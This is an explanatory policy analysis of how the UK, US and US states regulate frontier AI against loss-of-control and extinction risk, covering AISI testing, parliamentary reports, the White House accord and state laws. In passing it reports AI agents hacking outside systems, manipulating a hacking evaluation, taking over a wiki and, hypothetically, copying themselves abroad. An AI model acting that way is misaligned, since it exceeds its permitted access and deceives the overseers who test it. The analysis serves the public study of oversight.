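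Narayan first took a clear position in an interview at the end of the month. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that he wanted Britain to take a lead in addressing the threats from AI. When asked about Coxon's warning, he said the risks had grown, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). He also said that testing AI was not enough. That was a real advance on January, when Lloyd told the Lords that testing models in close collaboration with the companies was the best way to proceed. But Coxon had warned about extinction, and Narayan's call for stronger defences responds to a somewhat different warning.

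Three days later he complained that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and said he wanted the government to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). This is reasonable advice about tone, because a minister has to think about medical research as well as disaster. But it does not help answer the question Coxon raised, because a middle ground between two attitudes is not an estimate of how likely AI is to kill people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% will think much of the gloom is justified.

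He was much less relaxed about hacking. On 3 November, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026) reported that he thought neither public bodies nor companies were ready for one. Just over three weeks later, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions.

Ministers had good reason to concentrate on cyber defence. Cyberattacks were happening, stronger defences are useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence, and they would make it harder for an AI that escaped its developers to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of measure.

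This is an incomplete answer to loss of control. If, as Narayan forecasts, a serious breach by today's attackers is extremely likely, nobody should expect the same defences to hold against something much more capable. Recent OpenAI models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. Better defences also can't change what an AI will try to do, so a bank that improves its own security doesn't make someone else's AI safe.

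### The prime minister's four principles

When Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, the session began with the DWP attack. He told MPs that hackers had used AI tools in the attack, and that he had "something significant to say about AI" later in the session (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He returned to AI when Byrne asked how the government would defend the country against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe".

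Burnham answered by reading from the letter that the directors of the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he says that he took considerable advice before speaking, that he does not want to alarm anybody, and that AI has huge potential to do good. He also says he has been advised that governments will need to take the "decisive decisions" while Britain prepares for and holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. That period is roughly the next year, whereas Leong had spoken in January of how AI might develop over the next five, ten or twenty years.

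He then set out four principles, which he called the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

| Principle | What Burnham said it meant | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene | Who would intervene, and with what authority |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly | What happens to a developer that keeps quiet |
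| Independent verification | Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories | What follows if the experts find that they are not |
| AI for good | Developers maximise the benefits and keep their models away from bad actors | What to do about a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands |

The first principle is the one that bears directly on extinction. The institute's directors had told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model always acts as its developers intend. If a government made the first principle a legal condition for building frontier AI and applied it strictly, no company could meet it today. The principle is hard to oppose as an aim, which may be why Burnham began with it, but a company can agree to it without committing to stop if it falls short.

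In his fourth principle, Burnham wanted developers to concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors. That would help against terrorists and hostile states, but it does not address harm done by a good actor's own AI, as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems.

Byrne asked whether the laboratories would go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed because "even they are becoming worried". Worried executives may well welcome a common rule, but they might not accept a particular one, especially if it lets outsiders examine what a company would prefer to redact.

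Downing Street's own version of the announcement, published that afternoon, contains Burnham's warning that the world is approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and his demand that nations "draw a line in the sand" by agreeing that people must always keep control. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) adds that he had pressed Amodei and Hassabis that weekend on what they were seeing in their research and how concerned they were about the pace of progress. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle the disagreements between departments that tend to delay legislation. Its stated purpose is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as to manage it safely, and it might spend most of its time on the opportunities. Burnham also promised to put AI safety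 at the top of the G20 agenda, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact".

When Byrne asked about safety and loss of control, Burnham gave the most direct answer of any minister that year. Lloyd had said in January that people disputed whether superintelligence was achievable. Burnham accepted that AI might soon improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling, and he treated this as a problem for heads of government. But he did not say what losing control might lead to. The phrase "potentially significant consequences for harm", in the letter he read from, could also describe harms far smaller than extinction.

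That silence matters mainly because it hides how much is at stake. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months together. That is alarming, but ministers have a good idea of how much to spend on hackers. Extinction would justify much stricter precautions, and a government that speaks only of "harm" doesn't have to say which threat it is preparing for. There is a case for avoiding the word "extinction". Keeping control of AI also prevents extinction by uncontrolled AI, so a government could do the right things without mentioning it. A prime minister who did mention it might cause panic, or lose the attention of governments that find the idea absurd.

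### "Incredibly worried"

Narayan went further within two days. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*, a Press Association report of 2 December, writes that Narayan "suggested he is worried" that AI could lead to human extinction. Powell (2026), in *Ai Apocalypse*, quotes him as telling Times Radio he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility. Powell was summarising another journalist's column, and Lynch's "suggested" is more cautious, so it is not certain how directly Narayan applied those words to extinction. In both accounts, the minister responsible for AI treats human extinction as a real possibility.

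Fairfax and Foster had asked for almost exactly this in January. But the minister made his remark on the radio, where it lacked the standing of a formal statement to Parliament, and Foster had also wanted the government to make extinction risk a national security priority. Still, the minister had complained about doomerism only two months earlier, so this was a considerable change. He might reasonably say that the two remarks are consistent, since a person can be very worried about a danger and also think that colleagues talk about it unhelpfully. The DWP attack and the letter from the AI Security Institute both came between the two remarks, and either could have changed his mind.

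The government's position on legislation moved much less. In January, Lloyd had declined to speculate about bills in future parliamentary sessions. A new session has since begun, and the only bill in Downing Street's account of Burnham's announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether its own services should be covered. As described, the bill covers frontier AI developers only in so far as they run data centres. Burnham requested, but did not require, that these developers be transparent and cooperate with the AI Security Institute.

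Ministers have said they are considering every option, but none has explained what further evidence would persuade the government to choose one. They have not publicly made a case for hesitating either, though a worried government could have respectable reasons to hesitate. Leong's question about which layer of AI to regulate is hard, a bad law could drive laboratories abroad without making anyone safer, and Burnham may think an international agreement should come first.

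## What can the British government make AI companies do?

The British government can make AI companies obey the same laws on personal data, competition, online content and hacking as everyone else. It can only ask them to submit a model for testing, report that their agents have attacked someone, or stop training a system that might escape control. The companies have usually agreed, but in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting the AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced them.

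### What the law covers now

According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, did not say yes or no, but replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer to a similar question that October, and listed the rules that already apply, including data protection, competition and equality law.

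Some of these laws are strong. The Information Commissioner can demand documents from a company that mishandles personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. But if a company handled personal data properly while training a model that could copy itself across the internet, the Commissioner would have no grounds to intervene.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes closer to regulating development. It criminalises making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, so Parliament has been willing to ban a kind of AI and not only its harmful use. But the offence depends on what the tool is designed for, so it does not cover a general-purpose model that could escape human control.

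The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would mostly protect the organisations that AI might attack. According to Westminster Brief, ministers added data centres to the bill because of the cyber risks data centres face, and have promised to keep its scope under review. As introduced, the bill would also let ministers direct the organisations it covers to deal with cyber threats to national security, for example by isolating a vulnerable system. If an AI agent broke into a British water company, the company would have to report the attack within 24 hours, but the agent's developer would not have to report anything unless the bill covered the developer for some other reason.

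Ministers have one much broader power, which is to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in Britain. These regulations can ban specified activities or allow property to be seized, so in principle they might let ministers shut down a British data centre. But the emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and ministers would have trouble showing that a training run met this condition if the company insisted it was safe. The regulations also lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and no government has ever used these powers.

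### What AISI gets by asking

The government set up AISI to advise it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that governments need to understand AI better to regulate it well, so the institute would build up evidence and provide technical tools. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he said the new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications. Kyle (2025), a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah's committee, gives the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Lloyd's answer that October also mentioned "risks from autonomous systems". AISI's work on loss of control has since become some of its most important.

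Voluntary access has produced a lot, including all the AISI test results described above. After the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Few governments could have written the letter that AISI's directors sent to Andy Burnham in November.

Either side can end this arrangement, though, and in September it nearly ended. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Just over two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, this time alongside OpenAI. The White House wanted American officials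 to review the new models before AISI did, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI went on to test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. So persuasion worked within about five weeks. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, and neither AISI nor any minister had the legal power to delay it. The episode also showed that voluntary cooperation is vulnerable even when companies are willing, because a foreign government may ask them to stop.

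AISI lacks enforcement powers as well as access. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that AISI can advise a developer on how to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to act. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the company disagreed, the company could still release it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not want to become a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day Narayan announced that access would continue, said AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI offered instead to help the industry develop good practice, which might later inform formal technical standards. The paper also acknowledged that AI had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing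 their models. These positions are an unusual combination, because outsiders have the least chance of solving a problem with advice alone when it is inside the companies.

Parliament has had difficulty questioning AISI too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI gave evidence on 13 October. The delay may have been just poor administration by a busy organisation, but MPs can't easily judge whether voluntary testing works if they can't question AISI.

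### What happened to the promise

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's programme, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the speech did not include an AI bill.

The government did begin to draft a bill on frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the bill was meant to deal with public-safety risks without damaging innovation. According to the media reports it cites, the bill would have made the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Those two changes would have dealt with much of what went wrong in September 2026.

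The consultation was then delayed into the new year, a witness complained to a parliamentary committee in evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness also said the bill would be too narrow to help with systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". That was a fair criticism for anyone worried about discrimination or fraud, but the scope was about right for extinction risk, since companies have yet to build the models that might escape control.

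No bill appeared in that parliamentary session. One peer said in January 2026 that the delay was also bad for business, because companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be. Narayan offered a reason for waiting in February, when he told a committee of MPs and peers that static regulation may not suit a technology that changes so fast (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

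In April an MP asked him about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform the government's decisions. His reply did not address whether companies should have to pass such assessments before development. In June a peer told the Lords that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action".

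The summer's agent incidents shifted the government's position slightly. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In his letter to Liam Byrne the following month, he ruled out no options. He also said he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in *The Times* setting out the government's approach. More than two years after the election, the government has neither kept the promise nor said it has dropped it.

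### Ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed official account of what is missing. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust the technology. But it finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and names ten gaps. Four of them matter most for loss of control.

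**Model access.** The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached a similar conclusion in July. The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

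A law that required only "access" would be of little use, because a company could comply by handing over a model the evening before launch, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. AISI learned as much as it did about GPT-6.2 Astra because it could switch safeguards off. An effective law would have to specify how long testers get, which versions they see and what they are told about the model's training. At present, AISI is not told about training.

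**Training and internal use.** The report identifies insufficient controls on how companies train models, use them internally before release, and contain them. This gap bears most directly on extinction risk, because AI that improves itself would do so inside a company, before release. If Britain checked models only at release, the model AISI examined might be several generations behind the one doing the company's research.

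Besides a safety case, controls could require companies to tell the government before a very large training run or to keep untested agents off the internet. Inspectors would need to visit the companies and understand what they saw there, but few outsiders have the expertise.

**Incident reporting.** Britain has no general rule requiring AI developers to report when their agents have escaped or attacked someone. If the agents stole customers' personal details, the company that lost them would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner. If the agents stole no personal data, or the developer caught them in time, the government might never find out. Yet regulators learn most from near misses, because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

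A duty to report would have done little on the day of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not noticed it. Companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents well enough to notice such attacks. A duty to report would have made more difference when the agents took over a German wiki, because OpenAI seems to have kept quiet about that for months.

No British official can order a company to halt a dangerous project. The committee's summary describes the missing power as one to "restrict or halt deployment". A narrow reading of that phrase would let officials withdraw a chatbot from British customers but not stop the training of its successor. The power to stop training is the one that matters for preventing extinction, and Parliament would have to write it into the law explicitly.

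It would also have to decide who holds the power. A minister can act quickly and answers to Parliament, but might hesitate to offend the US government or deter investors. An independent regulator would be harder to lobby, but might be slower to make such a consequential decision. The committee thinks the government must decide which risks society should accept, informed by scientific research and accountable to Parliament.

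The other six gaps would matter even if nobody feared extinction, but each has some bearing on it.

| Gap | How it bears on extinction |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Without a limit, nobody can say when a model has become too dangerous to continue with |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies otherwise judge their own precautions, and have reasons to be lenient |
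| Safety evidence before release | This would put the burden of proof on the developer, though too late for harm done during training |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it |
| Liability and redress | Useful only as a deterrent to smaller failures |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff may be the first to learn that a project is unsafe, as David Robinson's account of OpenAI suggests |

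The committee makes recommendations on each gap. It says no single approach will be enough and suggests combining five: laws aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm is the most promising for preventing loss of control, because it would not depend on Parliament foreseeing how a model might go wrong. It would also be the hardest to enforce, since a court would have to decide how much prevention was enough for a danger nobody has yet experienced. The committee also asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

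Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. The closest thing to a reply so far is the four principles that Burnham announced on 30 November. Byrne told him that they echoed much of the report, and they do on transparency and independent verification. But Burnham meant them for other governments too, whereas *Guardrails for growth* deals mainly with what Britain should do at home in the short and medium term. None of the four principles would give AISI a legal right to see a model.

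### A bill to protect human rights

Two months before *Guardrails for growth*, another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill for quite different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about harm that AI is already doing to people's rights to equality, privacy and a remedy when something goes wrong. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

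The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators but nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. Its 20 recommendations include duties of due diligence for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). It also wants a new regulator. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

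The two committees agree that developers should carry more responsibility. One regulator could perhaps do both jobs, but they would be very different. Investigating whether a recruitment tool discriminates requires lawyers, statisticians and plenty of cases to study. Judging whether a laboratory can contain its next model requires people with the skills to build it. A government could pass a good bill on discrimination and surveillance and announce that it had regulated AI, without changing how companies train models or use them internally.

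### What the money buys

Ministers can spend money without a new law or any company's consent. They have announced £500 million in the Budget, an earlier £200 million, and £115 million for biosecurity and incidents involving AI agents. Adding these sums together could overstate the total, because governments often announce the same money more than once.

Only some kinds of spending are relevant to loss of control. Funding for handling agent incidents is, because it concerns AI that acts outside its instructions, and so is AISI's alignment research. Biosecurity spending is partly relevant, since better detection of new diseases would help against a pathogen designed by either a terrorist or an AI. Protecting hospitals and benefit systems from hackers is ordinary cyber defence and isn't relevant. More funding would not give AISI the right to inspect a model that a company withholds.

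### The case for asking

The strongest argument for the present approach is that most frontier developers are outside Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. It adds that Chinese developers increasingly publish models that anyone can download. If Britain demanded too much, an American company could decline to sell there. The White House's intervention in September suggests that a company might also be unable to obey both governments.

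Britain still has some power over these companies. It sets safety standards for imported cars and medicines, and could make testing by AISI a condition of selling frontier AI to British customers. It could also control what companies do in data centres on British soil. Google DeepMind, one of the three leading Western developers, has its headquarters in London. But Britain could not use these powers to supervise research in California that never reaches the British market. British law therefore could not prevent extinction by itself, but its limited jurisdiction is a weak reason for having no law at all.

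Narayan argues that fixed rules may go out of date, which is true of some rules. A law that applied only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power could miss dangerous models within a year or two. But Parliament does not have to put technical details in the law itself. The Health and Safety at Work Act has lasted since 1974 because it requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves regulators to update the details. A duty to report escaped agents, or a power to halt training, would make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for today's.

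Compulsion might also damage the goodwill AISI depends on. Researchers at the companies talk to AISI's staff as colleagues. If AISI could fine or shut down a laboratory, the laboratory's lawyers would probably take over those conversations, and AISI might learn less. Some of its experts might also not want to work for a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that both cooperation and access to talent must be protected.

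One solution is to give the powers to a separate regulator, while AISI goes on testing and advising. In aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules and a separate branch investigates accidents, so that pilots and engineers can speak to investigators more freely. AI companies would still know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator, and Britain has few experts to divide between the two. But the goodwill that ministers want to protect did not get Mythos 5.1 tested before its release.

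### Britain and the five tests

Measured against the five tests for an adequate response, Britain partly passes one and fails the others.

| Test | Britain in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government know what developers are building? | AISI sees many models before release, but has no right to and does not learn how companies trained them | Partly |
| Can it compel disclosure? | No law makes developers report test results, risks or agent incidents | No |
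| Can it stop a dangerous project? | No official has a specific power to do so | No |
| Will it act before the danger arrives? | The powers do not exist, and ministers have not said what evidence would make them act | No |
| Does its reach cover the developers that matter? | Most are abroad, and no agreement binds them to British rules | No |

The partial pass on knowledge is more valuable than it looks, because AISI's work has changed what the prime minister says about AI, and without it ministers would depend on what the companies told them. Britain can do little about the failure on reach, at least until other governments agree to common rules. The other three failures are matters of domestic law, and the government could begin to fix them with the majority it has had since 2024.

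Parliament can legislate quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of receiving the bill. It could do the same for AI, and officials could prepare a draft now. But emergency legislation works only if ministers hear about the danger in time, and a company that discovered a danger in its own laboratory would have no general duty to tell them.

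## What have the United States, the European Union and China done?

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Companies that offer the most capable models there must assess the risk of losing control of them, and officials can order a dangerous model off the European market. Most of the leading developers are American, but the US federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six companies. California requires safety reports, and New York will from January. China's official guidance discusses loss of control openly, and its government could probably halt a project faster than the US or the EU could, but its binding rules deal mainly with what AI tells the public. All three have the least power over AI that a company doesn't release, and AI that improves itself would probably appear first inside a company.

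### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord is about frontier AI in general. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. Spam filters, for example, now officially count as Super Intelligence. The change also leaves officials without a separate word for AI that far exceeds people, so the White House's promise of "continued U.S. leadership on SI" is not necessarily a promise to build such AI.

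Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

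| Layer | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assesses the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
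| Committee of independent directors | Receives the auditors' reports and oversees repairs | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers training as well as release, so it nominally applies to the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also promise to monitor alignment so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This comes close to naming loss of control and describes the incidents of 2026 well, but such access is only a small part of loss of control.

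None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord's structure resembles the one American companies use for their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and made executives answer for their companies' internal financial controls. Jay Clayton, who chairs the AI task force as director of national intelligence, used to run the agency that enforces those rules. But financial auditors work to published standards and can lose the right to practise, while the AI auditors may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. Each company also hires its own auditor. If an auditor reported that a company's controls did not work, the accord would give no official a legal right to intervene.

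Outside auditors could still help, because they would give warnings to people who did not build the model. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore the same warning if an auditor gave it to independent directors.

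Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw it as companies "accepting responsibility". When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States should rely on evidence it can verify instead of faith in institutions.

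That suspicion is reasonable for any rule that costs every firm the same amount, since an audit that Google can easily afford could ruin a start-up. It is weaker for rules that spare small firms, as California's and New York's mostly do. The accord has its own risk of capture, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the companies may end up writing the rules that their own auditors apply.

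### What Washington can see

The US arrangement for testing models is also voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need attention. The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The government may not use the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers who refuse face no penalty, though Levi and colleagues think they could be at a disadvantage when bidding for government contracts.

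Officials finished the details in August. The White House had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what participating companies had agreed to. Hacking ability is worth measuring because an AI that escaped would probably need it. But a model that is mediocre at hacking could still sabotage research or hide its failures.

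The American civilian testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. CAISSI stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

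In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more money and influence. Both could happen, but while CAISSI's reports stay unpublished, nobody outside government can check whether officials have softened them.

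CAISSI is still doing some work. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that AI gives a person, such as someone trying to make a weapon, so the guide is more relevant to misuse than to AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

The federal government used to require more of AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A future president could invoke the act again without waiting for Congress, although companies might challenge that in court.

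American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell investors about serious risks to its business. Basu reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No federal law gives safety officials a comparable right to be told about such risks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first American state law written for frontier AI. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A hundred thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would take about a month to reach that total. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

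Those large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's or user's control. The legislature also cites "loss of control" among its reasons for passing the law, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks (*California SB 53*, 2025).

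SB 53 also covers AI that is not yet on sale. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, large developers must send the state's emergency office a quarterly assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. That goes further than anything Britain requires. The law also forbids lying about these risks and protects certain employees who report them.

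Incident reporting is less thorough. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that developers must report "critical safety incidents", including some in which they lose control of a model. But legislators narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the final law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent copied itself to servers abroad and its developer took a week to find every copy, the developer would not have to report a loss of control as long as nobody was hurt.

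Another category might still apply, because it requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack fell into this category, since the agents were manipulating an evaluation of their hacking skills, not of their honesty. A regulator trying to learn from near misses would want a clearer rule.

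New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
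| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Can an official halt a project? | No specific power | No specific power |

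The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.002% of $50 billion in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original New York law would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than either fine.

New York's law may still achieve more than California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. The department has long experience supervising banks that are reluctant to disclose their problems. As the technology changes, the new office could require more specific information from AI developers without new legislation each time.

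Its amendments also opened a gap. New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but the definition now uses revenue. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars on a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan has almost no revenue, so it could train an extremely powerful model and escape most of the duties in both states. The revenue test protects small businesses well, but it is a poor way to identify companies that might build something dangerous.

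Both laws also face federal opposition. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to override them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, by June the administration had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still a proposal in July.

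The administration argues that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. A strong national law would be better than differing state laws, because a developer cannot sensibly train one model for Texas and another for Oregon. But New York has already amended its law to match California's, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York officials can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of their own. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, the United States would lose its only compulsory safety reports on frontier AI.

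### The European Union's AI Act

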